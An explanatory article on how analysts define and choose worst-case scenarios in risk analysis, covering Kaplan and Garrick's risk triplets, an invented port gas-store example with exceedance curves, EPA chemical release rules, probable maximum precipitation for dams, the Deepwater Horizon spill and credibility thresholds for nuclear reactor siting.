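# How worst-case scenarios are defined and selected in risk analysis, from industrial hazards to AI catastrophe

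## What a risk scenario is and why analysts choose a worst one

Risk analysis is the study of what could go wrong with an activity, how likely it is, and how much harm it would cause. Engineers use it to design chemical plants, governments to prepare for floods and epidemics, and insurers to make sure they can pay claims. More recently, researchers have used it to study whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Analysts cannot examine every way a disaster might unfold, so they describe a limited number of cases, called scenarios, and often give most of their attention to a bad one, the "worst case". Some use this phrase to mean the largest accident that is physically possible, others mean the worst one worth preparing for, and an insurer may mean a financial loss with a given probability.

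A scenario is a chain of events from an initiating cause to a harm, described in enough detail for someone to estimate the consequences. *The Words of Risk Analysis*, a set of lecture slides by Haugen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives a typical example. Gas leaks from a flange, which is a joint between two pipes. A detector raises the alarm, but the shutdown system fails to stop the flow and the gas catches fire. The firefighting system puts the fire out in about an hour. Nobody is injured, but the plant loses 20 days of production. Each safety barrier in such a chain either works or fails, and each combination of these outcomes is a different scenario. If the firefighting system had also failed, the same leak might have killed people. An analyst can therefore usually construct a worse case from the same cause by assuming that one more barrier fails.

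*Scenario Best Practices* (Strong, Carpenter and Ralph, 2020), a guide from the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, uses "forecast" for the most likely development and "scenario" for something that could happen if certain assumptions hold. It also distinguishes three terms that people often confuse: probability, possibility and plausibility. Probability comes in degrees, so analysts can rank futures from more to less likely. Possibility is a yes-or-no matter. Plausibility concerns whether an account of the future is credible, and the people who write a scenario may well disagree about this with the people who have to act on it. Much of the argument about worst cases is about whether a scenario must be plausible or merely possible, and who gets to judge.

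### Risk as a list of scenarios

The definition of risk that much of the field starts from comes from two American engineers, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions:

1. What can happen?
2. How likely is it?
3. If it does happen, what are the consequences?

Each answer to the first question is a scenario, *s*. The analyst gives it a probability, *p*, and a measure of damage, *x*, and the three together form a triplet ⟨*s*, *p*, *x*⟩. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

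R = {⟨*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ⟩}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, N

Without the probabilities, each scenario is paired only with its damage, and Kaplan and Garrick call this set of pairs the hazard. By their definition, a worst-case scenario with no probability describes part of a hazard but not yet a risk.

They use "probability" to mean a degree of belief based on the available evidence, and "frequency" to mean how often something happens in repeated trials. An analyst can therefore assign a probability to an accident that has never occurred. There is a separate dispute about whether anyone can do this responsibly under deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of outcomes.

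Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents, had objected that such a list can never be complete, and that however careful the analysts were, the scenarios to worry about were the ones they had missed. Kaplan and Garrick accept this and add a category called "other" for everything nobody has thought of. They estimate its frequency from the fact that no such accident has happened in all the years of experience so far. TU Delft's teaching text *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* still adds this category, on the grounds that the possible scenarios are infinite in number. But a triplet needs a damage as well as a probability, and a long record without surprises is little help in estimating how bad the first surprise would be.

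Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) also use the triplet to define AI risk in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They insist that analysts both describe scenarios and estimate risk, because estimates alone give an incomplete picture and nobody can weigh one option against another using only scenarios.

### An invented example: the gas store beside the port

In this invented example, a company stores a toxic gas in several large tanks beside a busy container port, and a small town lies a short way inland. All the numbers are invented too.

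Disaster specialists would describe the situation in terms of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A hazard is the source of possible harm. The *Definition* of the word from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) covers both natural processes and human activities, so an earthquake and a tank of gas are both hazards. *Understanding disaster risk*, a page on UNDRR's information site PreventionWeb, explains exposure as the presence of people, buildings and other assets in the hazardous area, and vulnerability as the characteristics that make them more susceptible to harm. The dockers, the cranes and the sleeping town are all exposed. If the dockers carry gas masks, the town is more vulnerable than they are. Moving the tanks ten kilometres away would remove most of the exposure without changing the hazard.

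Three people at the company might give three different answers if asked for the worst case. The safety engineer describes the largest tank splitting open on a still night, when there is no wind to thin the cloud and the town is asleep. This is the technical worst case, the largest harm that the inventory and the physics allow if every safeguard fails. The finance director is more afraid of the economic worst case, a smaller fire that would kill one worker but wreck the loading equipment and close the port for months, while ships went elsewhere and factories inland ran out of parts. The shift supervisor, who has seen a few accidents, describes a leaking hose. This is the most credible case, the most likely scenario among those serious enough to matter.

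The table adds a burst valve to these three and ranks the four by financial loss. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that these are the only possible accidents and that at most one happens in a year.

| Scenario | Chance in a year | Deaths | Financial loss | Chance × loss | Chance in a year of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hose leaks during unloading | 9% | 0 | $1m | $0.09m | 10% |
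| A valve bursts and part of a tank escapes | 0.9% | 2 | $20m | $0.18m | 1% |
| The largest tank empties on a still night | 0.01% | 500 | $400m | $0.04m | 0.1% |
| A fire closes the port for months | 0.09% | 1 | $1,000m | $0.90m | 0.09% |

Expected harm is each scenario's probability multiplied by its harm, summed over all scenarios. The fifth column adds up to an expected loss of $1.21 million a year. Expected deaths come to about 0.07 a year, or one every 14 or 15 years on average. The port fire accounts for about three quarters of the expected financial loss and about 1% of the expected deaths, while the emptied tank accounts for 3% of the loss and almost three quarters of the deaths. The engineer and the finance director therefore agree on the facts but are measuring different kinds of harm.

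The last column is an exceedance curve in table form. It gives, for each size of loss, the yearly probability of a loss that large or larger, which analysts calculate by adding up the probabilities from the bottom of the list. A loss of $1,000 million or more has a 0.09% chance. Adding the emptied tank's 0.01% gives a 0.1% chance of a loss of $400 million or more, and so on up to the hose. Four scenarios produce a curve with only a few coarse steps. To get a nearly smooth one, modellers of storms and earthquakes typically simulate tens of thousands of events, according to a guide from UNISDR (now UNDRR).

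The curve also gives expected harm. UNDRR's *Methodology* for its country risk profiles defines the average annual loss, another name for expected yearly loss, as the area under the exceedance curve. On the port's staircase, the first $1 million of loss has a 10% chance of occurring, the next $19 million a 1% chance, the next $380 million a 0.1% chance and the last $600 million a 0.09% chance. Multiplying each slice by its chance and adding the results gives 0.10 + 0.19 + 0.38 + 0.54, or $1.21 million again.

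A return period is the inverse of a yearly exceedance probability. At the port, losses of $20 million or more have a 1% chance in any year, so $20 million is the 1-in-100-year loss. The expression misleads people because it sounds like a timetable. PreventionWeb's *Deterministic and probabilistic risk* gives the example of a 1-in-100-year flood. The owner of a newly bought house has about a one in five chance of seeing one within 25 years, and the chance that one hits a new bridge within 50 years is almost two in five. The general formula for the chance of at least one such event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the yearly probability. It assumes that one year's outcome does not affect the next, so a flood last spring does not make another this spring any less likely.

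### One scenario is one point on the curve

A scenario with a probability and a loss fixes a single point on an exceedance curve. On the curve for financial loss, the emptied tank sits at $400 million and 0.1%. The accident's own probability is only 0.01%, but the curve's height at $400 million also includes the probability of the port fire, which costs more. On a curve for deaths, the emptied tank sits at 0.01%, because no other scenario kills nearly as many people. The same accident therefore marks the 1-in-1,000-year financial loss and the 1-in-10,000-year death toll, so calling it "a 1-in-1,000-year scenario" is incomplete unless the analyst also says which harm the curve measures.

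A scenario cannot be plotted without a probability. Suppose the company publishes the emptied tank as its worst case, with 500 deaths and $400 million of damage, but leaves out how likely it is. If the chance were 1% a year, the scenario would add $4 million to the expected yearly loss. If it were one in a million, the scenario would add $400. Even a detailed description of the accident would not show which figure is right. The worst case alone can still help someone building a wall around the tank, but it cannot be used to calculate expected harm.

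Kaplan and Garrick call it misleading to define risk as "probability times consequence", or expected harm, because this equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. The port fire adds $0.9 million a year to the expected loss, and a $1 million leak that happened nine years in ten would add the same amount. The company could pay for the leaks out of its maintenance budget, but the fire might bankrupt it. Kaplan and Garrick treat risk as the whole curve, or strictly speaking a family of curves, because the analyst is also unsure how often each scenario would occur. An average hides the most when the distribution of harm has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large events make up much of the total.

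### What people want a worst case for

Even if the whole curve describes the risk better, analysts usually justify picking one bad scenario from it on the grounds that many decisions require a specific event. PreventionWeb compares this to a stress test. To find out whether a hospital could cope with a major earthquake, analysts have to specify the earthquake. The most suitable scenario depends on the decision.

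Plant designers need to set a load that the structure must survive. A containment wall around the port's largest tank has to hold everything in the tank, however unlikely a spill is. Designers therefore lean towards the technical worst case, or something near it. A guide to national risk assessment on PreventionWeb describes the same habit in earthquake engineering, where one method is to identify a single scenario, usually the most adverse. The guide notes that people may see this as simpler and more conservative than weighing all possible earthquakes. Conservative here means choosing assumptions that overstate harm in order to stay on the safe side. This means spending money on strength that the plant may never need, and the overstatement grows when an analyst combines several cautious assumptions. Fixed scenarios are rarely the only tool. Touzet and colleagues looked at the nuclear, aviation,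 cybersecurity, financial and submarine sectors and found that all of them combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic assessment of the rest.

Emergency planners need a scenario that unfolds hour by hour, because they must decide how many ambulances to keep, which roads to close and whom to warn first. It should strain the emergency services but still leave them something useful to do. The leaking hose is too mild to test anyone beyond the company's own crew. The emptied tank may be too severe, if most of its victims would die before the first ambulance arrived. The town's fire brigade would probably learn more from a large but partial release, somewhat worse than the burst valve.

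An insurer, or a company deciding how much money to hold in reserve, mainly needs to know the size of the loss at a stated return period, and the story behind it hardly matters. The insurance trade often calls this figure the probable maximum loss. PreventionWeb gives 1 in 100 and 1 in 250 years as typical return periods. At the port, the 1-in-200-year loss is $20 million, the cost of the burst valve. The fire and the emptied tank are rarer than that, with a combined chance of only 0.1% in any year, so a company could meet this standard and still hold too little to cover either of its two worst accidents. Despite its name, a probable maximum loss is the loss at a cut-off somebody has chosen, and larger losses are possible.

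Worst-case scenarios are hardest to communicate to the public. Officials like a vivid worst case because it gets attention, and UNISDR names communication as a use of such scenarios, whether the event is a severe one from history or a hypothetical worst. People who live near the tanks have reason to know how far a cloud could drift, what to do if the siren sounds, and how likely such a release is. A worst case alone leaves out the likelihood. PreventionWeb warns that a single worst case may seem so extreme that people find it unrealistic, while a single "most likely" case may understate rare catastrophes. It suggests taking several scenarios from one probabilistic model, so that each comes with its likelihood. For the town, that would mean describing releases from the hose, the valve and the tank together, with the chance of each.

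### The names are not standard

The labels in the port example do not come from a single official typology, so writers who use them should explain what they mean. Haugen and Rausand define the "worst-case accident scenario" as the highest-consequence scenario that is physically possible, however unlikely. Their "worst credible accident scenario" is the highest-consequence scenario that an analyst finds plausible. PreventionWeb, which recommends taking a "worst case" from a probabilistic model, uses the term for the scenario with the maximum losses in that model. That scenario has a probability, and its losses may be far below the physical maximum. "Economic worst case" is a plain description that appears in neither vocabulary.

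"Most credible" and "maximum credible" are easy to confuse. The most credible case at the port is the leaking hose, because it is the most likely accident that does real damage. The maximum credible case is the worst scenario that still meets a stated threshold of credibility. If that threshold is a chance of at least one in a thousand per year, only the hose and valve scenarios qualify, and the maximum credible accident kills two people. Lowering the threshold to one in ten thousand adds the emptied tank, and the maximum credible accident then kills 500.

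## Technical worst cases: the most that could physically happen

The safety engineer at the port, who fears the largest tank splitting open on a still night, has a technical worst case in mind. In terms of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, the analyst assumes that every safeguard fails, ignores the probabilities and takes the greatest damage *x* among all the scenarios *s* in some set *S*:

technical worst case = max {*x*ᵢ : *s*ᵢ ∈ *S*}

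The formula does not specify what belongs in *S*. Two emptied tanks would kill more people than one, and two emptied on the night of a festival would kill even more. A regulator or a profession therefore writes rules that limit the set, and usually replaces harm with something easier to calculate. Under American rules, the worst case is the greatest distance for toxic chemicals, the greatest depth of water for extreme rain, and the largest number of barrels for oil spills.

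### The EPA's chemical accident rule

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires the owner of a plant that holds more than a threshold quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances to file a risk management plan (40 CFR Part 68). The plan must include a worst-case release, which EPA's guidance defines as the release of the largest quantity of a substance, from the failure of one vessel or pipe, that results in the greatest distance to an endpoint. The endpoint is a set concentration for a toxic gas and can be a set blast pressure for an explosion. The distance is how far the cloud or blast travels before it weakens to that level.

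Owners have little say in the assumptions. A checklist from South Carolina's environmental regulator, SCDHEC, lists most of them. The owner starts with the largest amount held in any single vessel or pipe. For a toxic gas under pressure, the owner assumes that all of it escapes over ten minutes, so a tank of 100 tonnes releases ten tonnes a minute. A toxic liquid is assumed to spill all at once and, if nothing contains it, to spread into a pool one centimetre deep. At that depth, 100 cubic metres cover a hectare. The owner then calculates how fast the pool evaporates, using the highest daily temperature of the past three years. For a flammable substance, the owner assumes that the whole amount turns to vapour and explodes.

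The regulation also requires the owner to assume a wind of 1.5 metres per second, barely enough to feel, and very stable air, as on a calm, clear night. The cloud thins slowly in these conditions. The owner may assume weather that would thin it faster only if three years of local records show no conditions this still.

A plant's owner cannot count safeguards that need power, a moving part or a person to operate them when defining the worst case, but may count passive ones, such as a wall around the tank. The owner may also count administrative controls, according to EPA's *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity*. If the plant has a rule that operators never fill a tank more than half full, the owner can take half a tank as the worst case.

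Distance determines which scenario is worst, so a smaller tank may qualify instead of the largest if it is hotter, under higher pressure or closer to the site boundary. Distance is only a rough measure of harm, because a cloud that reaches eight kilometres across a desert may endanger nobody and one that reaches two kilometres in a city could kill hundreds. The owner must therefore also report which homes, schools and other "public receptors" lie within the distance.

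The number of worst-case scenarios an owner must report depends on the plant. EPA's *How many worst-case release scenarios must be analyzed and documented* explains that a process qualifies for Program 1, the lightest set of duties, only if its worst-case release would not affect any public receptor. The owner must report one scenario for each Program 1 process. For the more demanding Programs 2 and 3, one scenario can cover all the toxic substances on the site and another can cover all the flammable ones. The owner must add more if a release elsewhere on the site could reach different members of the public.

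Owners in Programs 2 and 3 must describe milder accidents as well as the worst case. The regulation calls these alternative release scenarios, and *40 C.F.R. § 68.165* requires one for each toxic substance above the threshold and one for all flammable substances together. An alternative scenario has to be more likely than the worst case, but it should still reach an endpoint outside the fence if any such scenario exists. One of the regulation's own examples is a split transfer hose. The owner can take into account active safeguards such as sprinklers and automatic shut-off valves, and must record the reasons for choosing the scenario (J. J. Keller, *68.39 Documentation*). This freedom makes the alternative scenario more realistic and more useful to a fire brigade, but it also makes plants harder to compare, since two owners with identical tanks may pick different accidents.

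EPA is revising other parts of the regulation. It added new duties in 2024 and announced on 12 March 2025 that it would reconsider them, according to Trinity Consultants' *EPA Proposes Update to Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule* (2026). EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), published on 24 February, proposes changes to several of the 2024 provisions, including those on analysing safer technologies. The comment period had closed by 7 August, when the law firm Spencer Fane said in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) that it expected a final rule later in the year. The single-vessel and ten-minute-release assumptions predate the 2024 changes and were still in the regulation in February 2026.

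### Assuming that every safeguard fails

Engineers also construct worst cases for internal use, in a process hazard analysis. A team works through a plant piece by piece, asks what could go wrong, and rates each scenario for severity and likelihood. If five safeguards stand between a cause and a disaster, and each either works or fails, the same accident has 32 variants, more than a team has time to study. Teams therefore usually rate severity as if all the safeguards had failed, as the consultancy Primatech describes in *Worst-Case Scenarios in Process Hazard Analysis (PHA)* (2019).

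The team still counts the plant's safeguards when it rates likelihood, by multiplying in their chances of failure. Suppose that pressure in the port's largest tank rises dangerously once in ten years, the automatic shutdown fails one time in ten, and the relief system fails one time in a hundred. If these events are independent, the tank bursts with a yearly chance of 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/100, or one in 10,000, which is the 0.01% in the port table. With 500 deaths, the scenario adds 0.05 expected deaths a year. A team that forgot to count the safeguards would use the once-in-ten-years figure and get 50 deaths a year, a thousand times too many.

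Some teams make an exception for passive safeguards. When they rate severity, they assume that a blast wall holds, because it doesn't have to detect a fire and turn itself on as a deluge system does.

Primatech also warns that the scenario with the worst consequence may not carry the greatest risk. Suppose the shutdown failed but the relief system worked, and the smaller release killed ten people. That variant would occur about a hundred times as often as the full burst and cause twice as many expected deaths. A team that rated only the worst variant could miss this larger risk.

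### Probable maximum precipitation

Engineers who design dams estimate the greatest possible rainfall from past storms, because they can't look it up the way an owner can look up a tank's capacity. They call the result the probable maximum precipitation, or PMP. The standard American definition, from 1982, is "theoretically, the greatest depth of precipitation" that is physically possible for a given duration, storm area, place and time of year. The United States has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams, whose failure would probably kill people, and PMP has been the design standard for such structures for over 75 years. The fullest recent review of PMP is *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. It traces the method to a flood in March 1913 that killed more than 600 people in Ohio, Indiana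 and other states.

Meteorologists start with a catalogue of extreme storms. Few rain gauges were under the most intense ones, so surveyors went out afterwards and measured the water in any containers left outside. One such measurement, from a mason jar near Smethport, Pennsylvania, showed that 780 millimetres of rain fell in four and a half hours in July 1942.

The next step is storm transposition, in which the meteorologist decides where else a storm could have occurred and moves it there on paper. The valley below a planned dam may have only a century of records, too few to include its worst storm, but a place with a similar climate may have had a storm that severe. The National Academies call this trading space for time.

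The meteorologist then makes the storm wetter. In simplified form, the rain that falls, *P*, is a product of four things:

*P* = *E* × *q* × *w* × *D*

Here *q* is the moisture in the air, *w* the speed at which the air rises, *E* the efficiency with which the storm turns moisture into rain, and *D* the duration. Old records contain information about moisture but none about rising air. The method therefore assumes that at least one storm in the catalogue was already close to nature's limit for *E* × *w*, and raises only the moisture:

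maximised rainfall = observed rainfall × (maximum precipitable water ÷ precipitable water in the storm)

Precipitable water is the depth of water that would collect on the ground if all the vapour overhead condensed. Suppose a storm dropped 400 millimetres of rain from air holding 50 millimetres of precipitable water. If the air there could hold at most 65 millimetres at that time of year, the rainfall is multiplied by 65/50, or 1.3, to give 520 millimetres. Moving the storm to a drier valley, where the maximum is 60 millimetres, multiplies that result by 60/65 and reduces it to 480 millimetres. Practitioners cap the first factor at 1.5, a limit for which the National Academies found no clear justification. Mountains require further corrections. In the traditional method, the meteorologist finally draws a smooth curve over the highest results, so that gaps in the storm catalogue do not leave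 dips in the estimate.

Hydrologists use this rain to calculate a probable maximum flood. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *EP 1165-2-1* (1999) defines it as the flood from the most severe combination of weather and ground conditions "reasonably possible" in the river basin. Hydrologists adjust their assumptions about how much water soaks into the soil, how much snow melts and how fast the channels carry the water, to produce the largest flood they consider reasonably possible. Engineers use the result to set the height of a dam and the size of its spillway.

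#### Why the National Academies want a new definition

The committee mainly objects to the idea of a maximum. It found no compelling physical or statistical case that rainfall has an upper limit, and storms have exceeded PMP estimates. The hydrologist Robert Horton had argued for a limit, writing that a small stream cannot produce a Mississippi flood any more than a hen can lay an egg a yard wide. His analogy makes a limit plausible but doesn't give its size, which dam designers need.

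Much of a probable maximum precipitation (PMP) estimate comes from judgement. Over large parts of the eastern United States, estimates for storms shorter than a day depend heavily on whether the meteorologist thinks the Smethport storm could have happened there. The federal estimates assume it could have happened anywhere along a strip about 1,000 miles long, from northern Alabama to central New York, but not on the other side of the Appalachians. The committee calls this assumption plausible but says nobody has presented compelling scientific arguments for it. Several newer state studies put PMP 20 to 60 percent below the federal values, largely because they confine Smethport and a few other storms to smaller areas.

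The moisture step treats moisture and rising air as independent, but research suggests that wetter air also makes a storm more vigorous. In one-hour extremes, rainfall increases 1.5 to 2 times as much as moisture does, so this step may make the estimated maximum too low for short storms.

The committee proposes to define probable maximum precipitation (PMP) as a depth of rain "with an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded, for a specified climate period". Specifying the period lets estimates change as the climate warms. Defining PMP by its probability makes it a point on an exceedance curve, so it would no longer be a technical worst case. This would be useful to dam-safety agencies, several of which now compare the risks of different dams and need a probability to do so. Rough assessments put the yearly chance of exceeding current PMP values anywhere from one in 10,000 to one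 in 10 million, so two dams designed for their local PMP could differ by a factor of a thousand in their chance of receiving more rain than that.

The committee leaves the choice of probability to federal and state agencies together with dam-safety officials. If the standard were a storm with a one-in-10,000 chance of occurring each year at each high-hazard dam, the 16,000 dams would together face about 1.6 such storms a year. The committee rounds this to two dams a year at risk of catastrophic failure, which it thinks society would probably not accept. Such rare rainfall is also hard to estimate because observations go back only decades or about a century. The committee hopes that detailed climate simulations can make up for the short record within the next decade.

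PMP has nevertheless worked well as an engineering standard. American dams and nuclear plants very rarely fail because of a flood larger than the one they were designed for. This record is evidence that PMP is cautious, but it could be cautious without being a true maximum. An earlier National Academies committee saw many of the same flaws in 1994 but advised against immediate widespread change, partly because it had no clearly better method to offer.

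### Worst case discharge and the Deepwater Horizon

American oil spill law uses the term "worst case discharge". Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, a ship's worst case is the loss of its entire cargo in adverse weather. For an offshore or onshore facility, it is "the largest foreseeable discharge in adverse weather conditions". The difference makes sense because a tanker has a known capacity, whereas a well taps a reservoir that may hold far more oil than could escape before someone plugs the well. For exploratory drilling, federal regulations require the operator to plan a response to 30 days of flow from an uncontrolled blowout.

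A blowout in the Gulf of Mexico had already lasted much longer than that. Ixtoc I, a Mexican exploratory well, blew out in June 1979 and flowed until March 1980, releasing roughly three million barrels. It remained the Gulf's largest spill until BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon on 20 April 2010, killing eleven of the crew. Griggs (2023) calls Macondo the largest accidental oil spill in the world. Oil flowed for 87 days from a wellhead 5,000 feet below the surface. The official scientific estimate of the total, according to an encyclopedia article in the offline library RACHEL, is about 4.9 million barrels, or an average of about 56,000 barrels a day.

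BP's worst-case estimates were far above the actual flow from the Macondo well. Legal Planet's *Another information gap in the Gulf* (2010), published while the oil was still escaping, noted that BP's regional response plan put the worst blowout from an exploratory well at up to 250,000 barrels a day. The RACHEL article gives 162,000 barrels a day as the worst case in BP's application to drill Macondo. At 250,000 barrels a day, a blowout would release 7.5 million barrels in 30 days, more than Macondo spilled in 87 days.

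EDF's *Another BP leak* (2010), a blog post from an environmental group, cited a smaller worst case from the same plan, 177,400 barrels for sites more than ten miles offshore. The post treated this as the total for an entire spill and contrasted it with government estimates that had already passed half a million barrels. Given the other figures in the plan, the 177,400 barrels may have been a daily amount, and a worst case in barrels is easy to misread if the time period is missing.

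The serious error was to combine a pessimistic estimate of the leak with an optimistic one of the clean-up. BP claimed in its plan that contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day, according to a text from the national commission on the spill, hosted by the drilling contractors' association IADC. That was nearly ten times the highest estimate of Macondo's flow, yet the spill quickly overwhelmed the contractors. BP also had no tested way to stop a deepwater blowout except to drill a relief well, which takes months. A team following the process-hazard rule would have asked how bad the spill would be if the recovery vessels collected almost nothing and the well flowed until the relief well was ready.

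### Every maximum has a stopping rule

Any of these worst cases could be worse. The port has several large tanks, and the fire from one might rupture its neighbour. A storm could block the road out of town that night, or a cruise ship could be in the harbour. All of this is physically possible, and an analyst who ignored likelihood would have no reason to stop adding to the list. The size of the "maximum" therefore depends on where someone decides to end the scenario.

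EPA limits the worst case to a release from one vessel. In its guidance, it tells owners not to add together the contents of two tanks joined by a closed valve, and EPA's *Air dispersion models and accounting for multiple vessels* confirms that they need not model how releases from several vessels would compound one another. But in a request for information that Primatech summarised, the agency asked whether counting everything in one location would better represent the true worst case for plants that keep many small containers together on pallets or racks.

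Weather Bureau meteorologists acknowledged in a 1966 report that moving storms without limit and combining the highest values of wind, moisture and every other variable would give unrealistic results. They therefore combined near-maximum values of some variables with high values of others, and used judgement at several steps. In the 1950s the Bureau had replaced "possible" with "probable" in the term "maximum possible precipitation" because it was unsure of its data, but it said that it did not mean to change the values.

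These limits are judgements about likelihood, even though a technical worst case is supposed to leave likelihood out. The oil law's definition includes "foreseeable", and the Army Corps' includes "reasonably possible". EPA's single-vessel limit uses no such word, but its natural defence is that two tanks rarely fail together. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of bursting in a year and the failures are independent, the chance that both burst in the same year is one in 100 million. But a single event can destroy both, as when one tsunami disabled most of the backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011. If an earthquake strong enough to split both tanks comes once in 1,000 years, the double release is 100,000 times as likely as the independent calculation suggests. Containers on the same rack are exposed to the same fire, so a one-container limit is hardest to defend in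 the case EPA asked about.

Defenders of fixed rules can accept all this and still prefer them. If every owner assumes that one full vessel empties in ten minutes on a still night, a regulator can compare many plants and see which could threaten a town. An inspector can check the result from the size of the tank and the plant's written limits. An owner cannot exclude a rupture by arguing that it is very unlikely, because likelihood is not an input. If EPA asked for the worst *plausible* accident instead, owners would have a financial incentive to judge serious accidents implausible. The World Meteorological Organization made a similar case for PMP in its 1973 manual, writing that applying the same procedure across a region makes design, safety and cost more uniform.

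Comparability is a better defence of worst-case estimates for tanks than for rain, because estimating probable maximum precipitation (PMP) relies on expert judgement at every step, which makes the results much less comparable. Inspectors assessing the same tank should reach nearly the same distance, but meteorologists may disagree about where a storm could have gone and how moist the air was. Some recent state studies also divide the map into fixed zones without smoothing between them, and the National Academies found that the PMP estimates in these studies jump sharply from one place to the next.

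A fixed rule also cannot prevent gaming altogether. An owner who replaces one 100-tonne tank with ten 10-tonne tanks cuts the worst-case quantity by 90% while storing the same amount of gas. This makes the town safer if the new tanks stand far apart, but may do little to reduce the danger if they stand in a row beside the same pipe. Even then, the smaller worst case could help the plant qualify for Program 1. A regulator could keep the single-vessel figure for comparing plants and ask for a second figure wherever a single fire or earthquake could open several tanks at once.

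## Credible worst cases: where analysts draw the line

The rules that limit how severe a technical worst case can be usually rest on an unstated judgement about likelihood. When analysts define a credible worst case, they make that judgement explicit by setting a test of credibility and discarding the scenarios that fail it.

The maximum credible case and the most credible case can both be written in the notation used for the technical worst case. Suppose *C* is the set of scenarios that pass the credibility test, and *H* is the set that do enough harm to matter. Then:

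maximum credible case = the scenario in *C* with the greatest damage, *x*

most credible case = the scenario in *H* with the highest probability, *p*

In the port example, the maximum credible case changed with the threshold of credibility. The most credible case depends instead on the threshold of harm. If the company counts only accidents that kill someone, the most credible case is the burst valve instead of the leaking hose.

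Cenosco's *Step 4 Determine the most Credible Failure Scenario*, part of a handbook for inspection software, describes a typical credible failure. Methane leaks from a 6-millimetre hole at about 650 kilograms an hour but does not ignite, and production stops for two days during a temporary repair. Someone deciding how often to inspect a pipe needs a case like this. By contrast, the "maximum credible accident" of early nuclear regulation involved a melted reactor core.

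### Four tests of credibility

The simplest test of whether an accident is credible is whether something like it has happened before. This test works badly for new technology and rare events, and people have to decide what counts as "like". The textbook *Risk Assessment* describes a meeting in 1990 at which new engineers discussed the dangers to a research reactor in the desert. The idea of a large airliner crashing into it drew laughter, as it would not have after 11 September 2001. There was already a near precedent in November 1972, when hijackers threatened to crash a Southern Airways jet into a research reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

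Another test is whether there is a known mechanism, a physical route from the cause to the harm. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, gave the example of a swimming pool that holds enough water to drown about 100,000 people. That number doesn't measure the pool's danger, because the water has no way to get into all those lungs. EPRI made the same argument about the radioactive material in a reactor. The test works well for ruling out absurd worst cases, but analysts can apply it only to mechanisms they know about.

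Where neither history nor physics settles the matter, analysts rely on expert judgement. *Risk Assessment* recommends using a team of specialists and never dismissing a consequence until someone has proved that it is not credible. This is too strict if taken literally, since almost nobody can prove that, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to leave a scenario out. When Britain's Health and Safety Executive assessed the first safety reports under the country's 1984 major-hazard regulations, it found that operators had often dismissed rare, severe accidents as "non credible" on assumptions they had not justified.

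The remaining test is a numerical cut-off, usually in events per year. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) is the source for the American figures from around 1970 in the table below. Wellock is the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over safety regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) after Congress abolished the AEC in 1974.

| Who used the figure | Yearly frequency | What it applied to |
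|---|---|---|
| British nuclear regulator, natural hazards | 1 in 10,000 | Storms, floods and earthquakes that a plant's design must withstand |
| British nuclear regulator, plant faults | 1 in 100,000 | Internal faults that the design must withstand |
| AEC staff, informal goal | 1 in 1 million | All major accidents at one reactor together |
| Khan and Abbasi, chemical plants | 1 in 1 million | One accident scenario |
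| US industry method that the NRC endorsed in 2020 | 1 in 2 million | The rarest sequences that analysts normally assess in licensing advanced reactors |
| AEC staff, informal goal | 1 in 10 million | One accident scenario |
| AEC, environmental statements | 1 in 100 million | The AEC's estimate for "Class 9" accidents, its most severe category, which it called not credible |

These figures differ by a factor of 10,000, partly because they apply to different things. A cut-off for a single scenario also depends on how finely the analyst divides the accidents. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in a million reactor-years (years of operation of a single reactor). If an analyst splits this into 20 equally likely scenarios, one for each weld, each has a frequency of once in 20 million reactor-years. All of them fall below a cut-off of once in 10 million, although the pipe is no safer. An overall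 limit prevents this only if someone adds the scenarios back together.

Nobody can check a probability as small as one in 10 million per reactor per year against experience. A thousand reactors would have to run for 10,000 years before we should expect one such event.

### The maximum credible accident in reactor siting

In the 1950s, companies that wanted to build a reactor in the United States had to tell the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) what would happen in the "maximum credible accident". They made very different assumptions about how much radioactive material would escape and how large a dose was tolerable. The AEC therefore issued siting criteria in 1962, and its staff published a worked example. That example, *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962), defines the maximum credible accident as one with a potential hazard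 at least as great as that of any other accident "considered credible during the lifetime of the facility".

For a water-cooled reactor, the credible worst case was usually the complete rupture of a major coolant pipe. The water flashes to steam, the fuel melts, and radioactive material escapes into the reactor building. DiNunno and colleagues assume that all of the noble gases, half of the iodine and 1% of the radioactive solids escape. Half of the escaped iodine then sticks to surfaces inside the building, leaving a quarter of the reactor's iodine in the air. They also assume that the building leaks 0.1% of its contents a day into a light wind that never changes direction.

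The AEC used the resulting doses to set distances. A person at the edge of the "exclusion area" for the first two hours should receive no more than 25 rem (an old unit of radiation dose) to the whole body, or 300 rem to the thyroid. The same limits applied at the outer edge of a wider "low population zone", but for someone exposed while the whole cloud passed. The nearest population centre had to be at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as the edge of that zone. DiNunno and colleagues stressed that these doses were reference values for comparing sites and that the AEC did not consider them acceptable for the public.

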